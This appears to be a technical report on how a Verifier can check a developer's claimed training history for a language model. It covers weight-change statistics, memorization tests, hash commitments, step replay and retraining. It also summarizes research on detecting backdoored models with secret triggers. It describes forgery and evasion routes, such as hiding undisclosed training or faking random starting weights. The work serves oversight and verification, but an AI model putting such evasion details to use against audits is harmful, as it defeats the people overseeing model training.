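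Long reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily move the weights much farther. In *ISO*, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied a 1.5-billion-weight model after more than 3,000 updates. Its singular values had shifted by about 0.01% of the weight norm. This shift was about 3% as large as the total movement, so the weights moved by roughly 0.3% of their norm. In another run, on a 4-billion-weight model, the corresponding figures imply movement of less than about 0.13% over the first 190 updates. Shiromani's measurements are similar, ranging from 0.06% to 0.15%.

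How easily the Verifier can find an undisclosed stage of reinforcement learning depends on which declared stage contains it:

- Suppose a pretraining segment moves the weights by 10% of their norm, and the hidden stage moves them by 0.3% at right angles to that. The weight change grows by less than 0.05%, far too little to detect.
- Inside a stage of supervised fine-tuning, even the largest ratio that Qi and colleagues found would increase the weight change by only about 1.5% if the two movements were at right angles. They found that the main components of these movements were in fact nearly perpendicular.
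- Between two declared stages, the Verifier can compare the last checkpoint of one stage with the starting weights of the next. These should be identical, so even a very small movement needs an explanation.

The reverse case, in which the Prover hides ordinary supervised fine-tuning inside a declared stage of reinforcement learning, should be much easier to detect. Measurements by Qi and colleagues suggest that the weight change would be about 6 to 250 times too large. Excessive fine-tuning would be even easier to detect. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model for two passes through a set of mathematics examples with fine-tuning it for 32 passes. The longer training produced extremely large weight changes with sharp spikes, while the reinforcement learning that followed changed the weights much less.

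A large weight change during reinforcement learning does not prove that a claim is false. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning moved one model with 14 billion weights about as far as one form of fine-tuning, and slightly less than another. The Verifier should compare a stage with runs of the same base model and training recipe where it can. The range from $\sqrt{1+x}$ to $1+x$ is a reasonable first guess for undisclosed steps inside an otherwise honest reinforcement learning stage, but the 2023 experiments tested it only for pretraining.

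### Counting the weights that changed

The Verifier can also count how many weights have exactly the same stored value before and after a stage. Over a few steps of reinforcement learning, almost all of them do. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) measured models from several families over 400 training steps and found that more than 98% of the weights were identical after intervals of up to eight steps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that about 99% were identical between successive copies of the weights sent to the machines that generate answers.

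Over a whole stage, more of the weights change. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined public models and counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later argued in *The Path Not Taken* that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers depends on their size. They used a relative tolerance that in effect requires the stored values to be identical.

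| Training | Unchanged weights | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in public models | 6–15% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Supervised fine-tuning in public models | 0.6–18.8% | *The Path Not Taken* |
| Reinforcement learning and preference training in public models | 68.5–96% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning in public models | 36–92% | *The Path Not Taken* |
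| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers | 69–91% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Preference training on unfamiliar data | 7–8% | Mukherjee and colleagues |

The last two rows show that the count doesn't identify the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the count depends mainly on how closely the training data resemble what the model would already produce. A Verifier who finds that most weights changed during declared reinforcement learning has reason to suspect training on unfamiliar text, but can't tell from the count alone whether the Prover used supervised fine-tuning.

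The number of unchanged weights also depends heavily on rounding. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for small updates to survive rounding in bfloat16, most of the previously unchanged weights changed. They also cite work in which far fewer weights stayed unchanged when stored with 32 bits. The Verifier therefore needs to compare files in the same format and know which format the Prover used during training.

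The published figures conflict in at least one case. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every post-trained version of Qwen3-14B that it examined, including one trained with reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* reports that 68.3% of the weights did not change in a reinforcement-learning model built on Qwen3-14B-Base. Different file formats, tolerances or starting models could explain the gap, so an audit should specify all three.

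The positions of the changed weights may provide further evidence. The same work compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from one model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap between two runs' changed weights (the number changed in both, divided by the number changed in at least one) was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. If a supposedly untouched model differs from its parent in the same pattern, this would suggest reinforcement learning, but it would reveal little about what the model had learned, because the pattern was much the same for different datasets.

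### What the direction of a change reveals

Two weight changes of the same size can teach a model entirely different things. To find out what a change does, the Verifier can subtract one checkpoint's weight matrix from another's and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the difference acts most strongly. For a matrix difference $\Delta W$, this gives

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i \, u_i v_i^\top$$

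Each $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is the output direction it produces, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. The terms with the largest $\sigma_i$ describe the largest changes to the matrix's output.

The decomposition can also show whether the Prover used LoRA or trained all the weights. LoRA represents the change to each matrix with a small number of terms, such as 16. Reinforcement learning on all the weights leaves many of them unchanged, but the change to each matrix still has almost as many terms as possible. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the average was over 99% of the maximum. If the Prover claims to have trained all the weights but the difference has only 16 substantial terms, the claim is probably false. Rounding can add many tiny terms, so the Verifier should check the terms' sizes as well as count them.

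The singular values of the full weight matrices are much less useful for finding an undisclosed stage. Qi and colleagues compared them before and after each post-training step, and the cosine similarity was always above 0.9999. This was true for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when the model's behaviour had changed a lot.

### Detecting hidden behaviours with *Watch the Weights*

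Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) use the directions in a weight difference to detect behaviours that a model learned during fine-tuning. They take the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. As the model processes text, they measure how closely its activations, the intermediate values of its computation, line up with each direction. They record the lowest and highest values for each direction on ordinary conversations and flag an input if any value falls outside its range.

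The method was tested on nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to answer harmful requests when a secret trigger was present. The backdoors had been inserted with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on manipulated feedback.

| Training method | Responses to triggered prompts flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
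| LoRA, one multi-trigger type | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 93.33–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, one trigger type | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weakest result to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. The method was less consistent on three models whose developers had trained them to forget certain topics. It flagged 36.21% to 95.42% of the responses to questions about those topics and falsely flagged up to 1.79% of ordinary conversations.

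These rates are for single inputs. If a model has an undisclosed backdoor, the method can flag a triggered prompt only if somebody sends one. The Verifier could run many varied prompts and read those that align most strongly with each direction, but would miss the backdoor if none of them contained the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan tried such an open-ended search on three public models, using a million conversations. They found directions related to mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They could check the results for one model, OLMo 7B, against its published post-training data. Three directions were related to Midjourney prompts, which made up only about 0.1% of the examples, but none were related to political content, which made up roughly 2% to 4%. A direction can therefore reveal a small part of the training data, but the lack of one doesn't show that a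 subject was absent.

A Verifier could apply the method to two successive checkpoints, using the earlier one as the base model. It might then run the declared training data through the later checkpoint and look for strong directions that none of the data explain. This remains untested. The experiments used fine-tuned models, and a model learns so many things during a pretraining segment that the strongest directions may reveal little about a small addition.

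The Verifier also needs the right earlier checkpoint. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the method to the finished weights without subtracting a base model, detection ranged from perfect for some models to nearly random for others.

### Describing a weight difference in words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train a model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. They make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known new behaviour. They then train a single set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these versions say what it was trained on when asked. Finally, they attach the adapter to fine-tuned versions that were not used to train it.

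In the main experiment, each version had learned to bring up a particular topic, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers made 4,760 such versions, trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. A language model rated how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 to 5. The adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the fine-tuned model what it had been trained on averaged 1.21, and trying to infer the topic from its answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38.

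The adapter scored 4.66 and 4.58 when the researchers replaced the codes with invisible characters, a kind of trigger absent from its training. They had trained it only on rank-1 LoRA changes, the simplest kind, but it also worked on higher-rank ones. It still performed well on changes to all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma3 model, but noticeably worse on those of the Qwen3 model of the same size.

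In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned each version of the model on 100 invented news stories about a single event. They trained a new adapter on 8,760 such versions to produce the headline the stories were based on, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The adapter did better than the comparison methods, including one that asked the model for a story and summarized it. But an adapter trained for one of the two experiments' tasks was essentially useless for the other.

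That is a serious limitation for a Verifier who doesn't know what kind of undisclosed training to look for. The scores also don't measure the false-alarm rate, because every test model in the main experiment had a hidden topic. An adapter that always names a topic could do well on this test and still name one for an honestly trained model. The Verifier would have to test the adapter on many honestly trained models before relying on its answers. Training the adapter would also require thousands of fine-tuned versions of the Prover's own model.

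## Tying the checkpoints to the claimed data and starting point

Smooth weight changes between checkpoints suggest that each checkpoint was trained from the one before it. They don't show which text the Prover trained on, or whether the first checkpoint was untrained. The Verifier therefore has to examine the first checkpoint and measure how well each later one fits the text it was supposedly trained on.

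### Testing whether the starting weights are random

Before training, a program fills each weight matrix with random numbers from a known distribution, usually a normal or uniform one whose width depends on the size of the layer. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed checking whether the first checkpoint still looks like such a draw. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of a layer's weights at or below each value $x$ with the share that the claimed distribution predicts:

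$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{measured}}(x) - F_{\text{claimed}}(x) \right|$$

If $D$ is larger in any layer than chance would plausibly allow, the Verifier rejects the claim of a random start.

They tried the test on two image classifiers, at a significance level of 1%. It detected training after 7 steps on average in ResNet-20, and after a single step in ResNet-50. By then, ResNet-20 classified 10.5% of its images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 1.1%, barely above the 10% and 1% expected from guessing.

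A language model would probably pass the test for longer, because its learning rate starts near zero. GPT-2 could train for about 300 steps before its largest matrix failed the test, according to the random-walk estimate with starting weights of standard deviation 0.02. The Verifier also has to allow for the number of matrices. GPT-2 has 50, so a truly random start would fail at least one test at the 1% level about 39% of the time unless the Verifier divides the significance level by 50.

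Deliberate forgery is a bigger problem, because the test checks the values in a matrix but not their positions. A Prover could draw fresh random numbers and put the largest where a trained matrix has its largest weight, the second largest where it has its second largest, and so on. The result has the right distribution and still points in nearly the same direction as the trained matrix. Choi and colleagues cite a 2022 attack on the 2021 scheme that also exploits the choice of starting weights, and conclude that statistical checks of this kind are too loose to prevent it.

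The test doesn't apply when a run openly starts from a trained model, as post-training does. For this case, Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust, in which the starting model comes with its own verified history. Errors add up along the chain, so if an honest history passes verification 95% of the time, a model that depends on three earlier ones passes all four checks only about 81% of the time.

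### Deriving the start and the data order from the dataset

The 2023 proposal takes the choice of starting weights away from the Prover. It relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character of the file gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Choi and colleagues have the Prover hash every item in the dataset, join the hashes together, and hash the result to get a random seed:

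$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the data, $\circ$ means joining end to end, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a 32-bit number that the Prover may choose, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Two public random number generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order become the validation set, so the Prover can't choose it either. A Verifier with the hashes of the data can recompute the seed and check that it gives the reported first checkpoint.

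Suppose the Prover trained on one dataset but claims another that differs by a single comma in one document. That document's hash changes completely, and so do the seed, the starting weights and the position of every document in the run. With 18 segments, only about one document in 18 would fall by chance into the same segment as before, so the checkpoints would fit the claimed order hardly better than a random one.

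The hash rule also blocks forgeries in which the Prover steers the weights with specially made data. To make such data, the Prover has to know the current weights, but the rule requires it to fix all the data before it knows any of them. Altering a batch afterwards would change the whole run. In theory, someone might design text that pushes the weights in a chosen direction whatever their current values, but Choi and colleagues know of no way to do this.

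Developers often don't have all their data when they start. Marin's developers, for example, switched to new data during the run. The rule can allow for this with a new seed for each new batch of data, as long as each batch is too large for the Prover to try out orders until one suits it. If the run passes through its data more than once, the Prover also has to save at least two checkpoints per pass. Otherwise every segment would contain the whole dataset, and the Verifier couldn't test the order.

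Reinforcement learning doesn't fit the rule, because a Prover could hash the list of prompts beforehand but not the model's answers, which depend on weights that don't exist yet. If a model had gone through reinforcement learning, a Verifier could therefore check its starting point and data order only for pretraining, unless the Prover kept other records.

### Measuring memorization

The hash rule tells the Verifier which data should have come in which segment. To find out whether they did, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model fits text better for a while after training on it. They define the memorization of a piece of text $d$ by a checkpoint $W$ as

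$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{mean loss on validation text} - \text{loss on } d$$

A positive value means that the model predicts $d$ better than average unseen text. This alone is weak evidence, because some text is simply easier to predict. The change between successive checkpoints removes most of that difficulty:

$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

In the invented example below, the mean validation loss falls from 3.20 at checkpoint 9 to 3.18 at checkpoint 10.

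| Text | Loss at 9 | Loss at 10 | $\mathcal{M}$ at 9 | $\mathcal{M}$ at 10 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal contract, claimed for segment 10 | 3.30 | 3.22 | −0.10 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Simple story, claimed for segment 4 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Held-out news article | 3.10 | 3.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The contract has the lowest memorization at both checkpoints because it is hard to predict. But it is the only text whose memorization clearly rises between them, as expected if the Prover trained on it in that interval. The story's memorization falls slightly as the story's effect on the model fades.

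Real differences between single texts are noisy, so the Verifier averages over many. A GPT-2 segment contains about 480,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model's maximum, so a 1% sample is 4,800 sequences. The Verifier computes the loss of the sampled text at two checkpoints. It also needs losses for equally large samples of validation text and of training text from the whole run. That makes four loss calculations per sampled sequence, and each takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text. With a 1% sample, the whole test takes $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 1.3%, of the computation used for training.

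### How clearly the effect appeared

In the GPT-2 run, average memorization of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, and then declined gradually. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues tested a data order other than the true one, so it depends on when the model trained on each segment. It also appeared in both halves of a run that went through the data twice in different orders.

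They then tested three Pythia models, whose developers had published the exact order of the data. The results depended on size and, in the smallest model, on the stage of training:

| Model | Middle of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Visible | Weak; trained and unseen text largely overlap |
| Pythia 410M | Clearer than at 70M | Not reported |
| Pythia 1B | Clearest | Still clear |

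A 1% sample, and sometimes a 0.1% sample, was enough to show the effect. Choi and colleagues suggest that the effect weakens late in training because the learning rate is smaller by then. It was also weak in the first GPT-2 segment, where the declared data stood out only slightly from the data of other segments.

Four small models from two families are too few to generalize from confidently. Still, the trend with size is encouraging for a Verifier, since the models it most wants to check are far larger. A Verifier could conclude little from a failed test at the end of a small model's training.

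### Testing the claimed order

Choi and colleagues use the jumps to test whether a segment's data really came in that segment. The Verifier computes the median jump at checkpoint $i$ for text drawn from the whole run. It then samples text from the claimed segment and counts how many pieces have a jump above that median. If the claimed order is unrelated to the checkpoint, each piece's jump has a 50% chance of exceeding the median.

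Suppose 65 out of 100 pieces do. The probability of getting at least 65 heads in 100 fair coin flips is

$$p = \sum_{k=65}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.0018$$

The Verifier can therefore reject the hypothesis that the order is unrelated to the checkpoint. If only 55 out of 100 sequences were above the median, the p-value would be 0.18, too high to reject it. But 550 out of 1,000 would give about 0.0009, so a larger sample can make up for weak memorization. With the 4,800 sequences of a 1% sample, even 52% of them above the median would give about 0.003.

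The Verifier can also pool the segments. If 12 out of 20 pieces are above the median in one segment, the p-value is 0.25. If the same happens in all 18 segments, the total is 216 out of 360, and the p-value is about 0.0001. This would support the claimed order as a whole while leaving any single segment in doubt.

These calculations treat the pieces as independent, which is only roughly true if several come from the same website or repeat each other. In this test, a low p-value supports the Prover's claim. Under the protocol, if the p-value stays high, the Verifier draws a larger sample and, if it is still high, investigates further, for instance by retraining the segment.

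Passing shows that the Prover trained on at least some of the segment's data at about the right time. Together with the hash rule, it also rules out most alternative datasets, because any other dataset would have had a different order. It doesn't show that the Prover used all the declared data, or that it used only that data.

### Estimating how much data the Prover left out

The jumps can also help detect data subtraction. Choi and colleagues use them to estimate the largest share of a segment's declared data that the Prover could have left out. The Verifier finds the jump that separates the lowest 10% of validation texts from the rest, and counts how many of the declared texts fall below it. Texts that the model trained on should rarely be that low. Texts that the Prover left out should behave like validation texts, so about 10% of them will be. Dividing the two shares gives an upper bound:

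$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of declared texts below the threshold}}{\text{share of validation texts below the threshold}} \;\ge\; \text{share left out}$$

The table shows how this works for two invented models. In the first, only 0.5% of the texts actually used in training fall below the threshold, compared with 8% in the second, which memorizes weakly.

| Share left out | $\lambda$, strong memorization | $\lambda$, weak memorization |
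|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.90 |

The bound is close to the true value for the first model, but for the second it is correct but useless: even when the Prover is honest, the Verifier can't rule out that it left out as much as 80%. A high value is therefore a reason to retrain the segment, but it doesn't prove that the Prover left anything out.

In the GPT-2 experiments, Choi and colleagues left out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data and computed the bound from a 1% sample, with 20 random seeds. The bound consistently separated honest segments from altered ones, including those missing only 5%. It was also close to the true value for honest segments of Pythia 410M and 1B, but not for Pythia 70M, where memorization was too weak. For Pythia 1B, the bound was still about 0.05 when checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, so the Prover doesn't need to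 save them very often.

The estimate assumes that the omitted texts resemble the validation texts. If a Prover left out only texts with near-copies elsewhere in the segment, the estimate might be too low, because training on a near-copy also improves the model's fit to the missing text. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Splices, averaged checkpoints and undeclared data

Memorization fades gradually, so a checkpoint in an honest run still fits the data from several earlier segments somewhat better than unseen text. In the simulated GPT-2 splice, this pattern ended at the join because the second run had used different data up to that point. If both runs had used the same data in the same order, the pattern would have continued across the join, and the Verifier would have had to rely on the weights instead.

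Invented checkpoints that average two real ones also fail the memorization test. A Prover could try to repair them by briefly training each one on the data claimed for it. Choi and colleagues point out that this extra training would move the weights farther, which might be detectable in the weight-change series. They didn't test the repair, so it is unclear whether a careful Prover could keep both memorization and weight changes within normal limits.

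None of these tests can detect undeclared text that the Verifier doesn't have, but the Verifier may be able to guess what that text contains. A government worried about a particular set of weapons documents could check whether its own copies suddenly become easier for the model to predict during any segment of training.

### Recognizing training data in newer models

Research on this question is usually called membership inference, which means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes the task as known to be difficult for large language models. One standard score it lists subtracts a text's loss under a reference model from its loss under the model in question. The 2023 jump is much the same score, with the previous checkpoint as the reference. A Verifier with a full series of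 checkpoints therefore has an advantage over most researchers in this field, who have only a finished model and must find a suitable reference elsewhere.

The most relevant recent evidence comes from Banaei and colleagues, who in October 2026 repeated the final pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with some of the text replaced. They drew the replacement text from 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by subject area and difficulty. AI2's original run used the same seed and otherwise identical data, so that run shows how well the model would have predicted each document without training on it. Many earlier studies compared training texts with unseen texts collected afterwards, and a test can succeed on that comparison just by detecting other differences between the two collections.

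Training on the documents once raised their likelihood on average, but rarely enough to identify any one of them. It was much easier to detect that the model had trained on a collection. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% significance level had an 80% chance of doing so. The test requires comparable documents that the model did not train on, and a nearly identical reference model that did not train on the documents in question. When Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training, 89% of the average effect remained.

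These results support the 2023 approach of averaging over thousands of sequences, and they explain why a Verifier shouldn't expect to learn whether a single copyrighted book or test question was in the training data. They are also promising for a Verifier who suspects a particular undeclared collection. However, 13 pairs would probably not be enough, because the previous checkpoint is a poorer reference than AI2's twin run. It lacks a whole segment of other training as well as the suspected collection.

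*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether a model, or text that it may have written, derives from a known training run. Based on earlier findings that models are more likely to repeat text from late in their training, the test looks for a correlation between the order of the training data and their likelihood. A Verifier who can query only the final model might use the same idea to check the claimed data order.

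Neither this work nor the OLMo 2 experiment repeats the 2023 test across successive checkpoints of a very large model. The OLMo 2 experiment used a model with about a billion weights, the same size as the largest that Choi and colleagues tested. The effect probably persists above that size, since it grew between 70 million and a billion weights, but the Verifier should confirm it on an honest run about as large as the Prover's before treating a failed test as evidence against the Prover.

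### Commitments made during training

All the tests so far use files that the Prover hands over after training, when it has had time to prepare them. A commitment limits what it can change. During the run, the Prover publishes the hash of a checkpoint or a batch of data but keeps the file private. If it later hands over a different file, the hash won't match.

Jia and colleagues proposed this for data in 2021. The Prover publishes hashes of its training data and later reveals only the data for the steps the Verifier wants to check. This stops a dishonest Prover from inventing data to suit the checkpoints once it knows which steps the Verifier has picked. To reveal even less, the Prover can build a Merkle tree by hashing each piece of data, then hashing those hashes in groups, and repeating until one hash is left. It can then prove that one document belongs to the dataset without showing the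 others.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that links such commitments into a chain. It begins with a commitment to the starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the program adds an entry with the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the validation results and a commitment to the new weights. It then computes

$$h_t = \text{SHA-256}\,(h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_t)$$

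where SHA-256 is a widely used hash function and $\|$ means joining end to end. Since each hash includes the previous one, changing an early entry would change all the later hashes. The auditor recomputes the dataset's commitment, works through the chain, compares the first and last weights with the claimed ones, and checks that the recorded results are consistent.

A chain like this shows that nobody altered the record after committing to it, but not that the record was true. A Prover could train on one batch and write down another, and every hash would still match. It could also compute the whole chain after the run had ended, unless it had to deposit each hash with an outside party during the run. If the entries contain only document identifiers, the Verifier should check that these are hashes of the texts, because otherwise the Prover could swap the text behind an identifier.

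When the Verifier checks an entry by repeating the training step, it has to compare the weights themselves and allow some tolerance. Comparing hashes works only if the calculation is exactly reproducible, because rounding differences of one part in a million would give a completely different hash.

### Replaying random steps during the run

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma combined commitments with repeated training steps in a system called Witnesses. A recording program runs alongside the training program and does the following at every step:

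1. Before the update, it records a compressed sketch of the weights and hashes of the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a random number from these records, and the number decides whether to repeat the step. In the experiments this happened for 1% of steps.
4. If the step is chosen, the program restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared procedure and compares the results.

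The Prover can't behave honestly only on the steps chosen for repeating, because the choice depends on what it has already recorded. If it trains on undeclared data for $k$ steps, and each has a 1% chance of being repeated and exposing it, the chance of escaping detection is $0.99^k$. This is about 0.7% for 500 extra steps, or 50% of a 1,000-step segment, and about 73% for 31 extra steps, the 1/32 addition from the Pythia experiments. Random repeats therefore reliably detect large additions but usually miss small ones, unless the Prover accepts more frequent checks.

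The sketch is a compact substitute for storing all the weights at every step. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of random perpendicular directions. Liu and Sharma prove that with $l$ directions, changing $l$ or fewer weights in a row of the matrix always changes the sketch, so a Prover can't hide an alteration by limiting it to a few weights.

When the Prover saves a checkpoint, the program also records a full hash of it and the values of $q$ weights at random positions, which it draws only after computing the hash. Suppose the Prover has substituted an altered checkpoint. If $N$ is the number of weights and $G$ is the smallest number that an alteration must change to leave the sketch intact, the chance that the sketch and all the sampled values still agree is at most

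$$\left(1 - \frac{G}{N}\right)^{q}$$

plus a negligible allowance for breaking the cryptography. If the alteration must affect at least 1% of the weights, 100 samples leave a chance of up to 37%, and 500 samples reduce this to 0.7%. The bound is much weaker for local edits. Take a single row of 3,072 weights in a model the size of GPT-2, with a sketch of a tenth as many directions as the row has weights. An edit could then escape the sketch by changing 309 weights out of 124 million. Even with 1,000 samples, the bound allows it to go unnoticed more than 99.7% of the time. The full hash is what protects against such edits after the commitment, since any change to the file changes the hash.

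Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and replaced training text, and were almost certain to detect the changes at amounts that earlier research had shown could plant harmful behaviour. They also tried to alter a 100-million-weight model so that its answers on chosen text changed but its sketch stayed the same. Every attempt left a detectable difference in the sketch. The records also include hashes of short stretches of the training text, which let a Verifier check whether a particular passage was in the data. None of the 2023 tests can confirm that a passage was absent, as these hashes can.

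On a model with 2 billion weights, the system slowed training by up to 19% and needed up to 11% more memory. The slowdown is close to the 20% overhead that Shavit expected developers to resist. The largest tests used two graphics processors, so the slowdown and extra memory on thousands of chips are unknown.

The guarantee also depends on the recording program, which runs on the Prover's own machines. The practical version hides its secret keys in deliberately obscured code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the Prover can't extract or imitate them. That may be reasonable for their intended use, a public leaderboard of research models, but a government with a strong motive to cheat could put far more effort into breaking the code. Liu and Sharma's formal proofs assume a different, slower program, which produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly.

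Witnesses assumes that the Verifier has the starting weights and can inspect them for anything undeclared, but makes no claim about them itself. A Prover could therefore do all its forbidden training before the recording begins, present the result as the starting point, and record every later step truthfully. For a pretraining run, the 2023 hash rule would close this gap, because the Verifier could compute the starting weights from the dataset and compare them with the Prover's. For post-training, the starting model would need its own verified record.

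## Retraining selected segments

A Verifier who doubts a segment can retrain it by loading the checkpoint at its start, training on the data claimed for it and comparing the result with the checkpoint at its end. Choi and colleagues use retraining as the decisive check on segments flagged by their less compute-intensive tests. Retraining takes as much computation as the original segment did, and it rarely gives exactly the same weights even when the claimed data is correct. The Verifier therefore has to choose a few segments to retrain and decide how large a difference in the weights to accept.

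### Measuring the reproduction error

1. Load the reported checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, together with the optimizer state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator.
2. Train on the claimed batches, in the claimed order and with the claimed settings, for the claimed number of steps. Call the resulting weights $\hat{W}_i$.
3. Measure the distance between $\hat{W}_i$ and the reported checkpoint $W_i$, and divide it by the segment's own weight change.
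4. Repeat the segment several more times and measure how far these repeats lie from one another, dividing in the same way.
5. Accept the segment if the error from step 3 is no larger than the differences among honest repeats can explain.

The reported run and the repeat may have moved different distances, so Choi and colleagues divide by the average of the two:

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2 + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert_2\right)}$$

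This is the reproduction error. It is 0 if the two results agree exactly, and about 1.41 if the two runs moved equally far in unrelated directions. The triangle inequality limits it to at most 2, which it reaches if the Prover did no training and reported the starting checkpoint again. Choi and colleagues call a segment $(\epsilon, \delta)$-reproducible if the error stays below the tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$, where hardware noise is the only source of chance. Raising $\epsilon$ lets more honestly reported segments pass, but also more falsely reported ones.

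The optimizer state also comes from the Prover, so the Verifier should check it. When the Verifier retrains segment $i-1$, the final optimizer state should roughly match the one the Prover supplied for the start of segment $i$. The verification system in *OVIG* compares the state at the end of each retrained segment, but its security analysis does not cover attacks on the optimizer state itself.

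### One segment that passes and one that fails

Segment 10 of the GPT-2 run has an estimated weight change of 126. Suppose the Verifier retrains the segment four times, and the resulting weights differ from each other by 3.9 to 5.0 (invented figures), or 0.031 to 0.040 of the estimated change. The Verifier then sets the tolerance at 0.06, which leaves some margin for a Prover using different machines.

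| | Honest segment | Segment with 50% more steps than declared |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change in the repeat | 126 | 126 |
| Reported weight change | 125 | 154 |
| Distance between the two results | 4.4 | 89 |
| Reproduction error | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The distance of 89 is a random-walk estimate. It assumes that the declared steps move the weights the same way in both runs, so only the 500 extra steps separate the results. Those steps cover $126 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 89. In a real run, the extra steps would also change the gradients of the declared steps that follow them, which would probably push the results farther apart.

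If the Prover adds a fraction $x$ of extra steps, the same reasoning gives

$$e \approx \frac{2\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{1+x}}$$

An addition of 1/32 then lengthens the weight change by only 1.6% but produces an error of about 0.18, more than four times the largest difference among the honest repeats. This probably explains why retraining exposed the small additions to Pythia 70M even in the first and last segments, where the weight changes showed no visible spike.

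Missing steps should follow the same square-root pattern, and one case from the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues comes close to it. A simulated Prover stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 steps. Their version of the formula divides by the repeat's weight change alone, so the 15 missing steps should produce an error of $\sqrt{15/50}$, or 0.55. The measured error was 0.58. This is weak support for the pattern because it comes from one segment of a small image classifier. The case also shows the danger of a loose tolerance, since the test allowed errors up to 0.65 and the segment passed with 30% of its training missing.

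### Why honest repeats disagree

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three digits turns 1,000 + 4 into 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, attributes most randomness in training to this variation, which often occurs because many threads add to one shared total as they finish.

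Jia and colleagues describe the effect by adding a small random term $z_t$ to each training step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla \hat{\mathcal{L}}_t + z_t$$

The entropy of the run, a measure of how many different paths it could take, provably grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially.

Longer segments can be harder to verify because a small difference in the weights also changes the next gradient, which can make the difference larger at the following step. The error in a long segment can therefore far exceed what the rounding alone would produce. If the noise terms only added up like a random walk, the noise and the weight change would both grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the reproduction error, as a fraction of the weight change, would stay the same.

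### The figures from 2021

Jia and colleagues measured reproduction errors on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. Each repeat used the same starting weights and the same batches as the original.

| What they repeated | Normalized error |
|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with deterministic operations | 0.569 |

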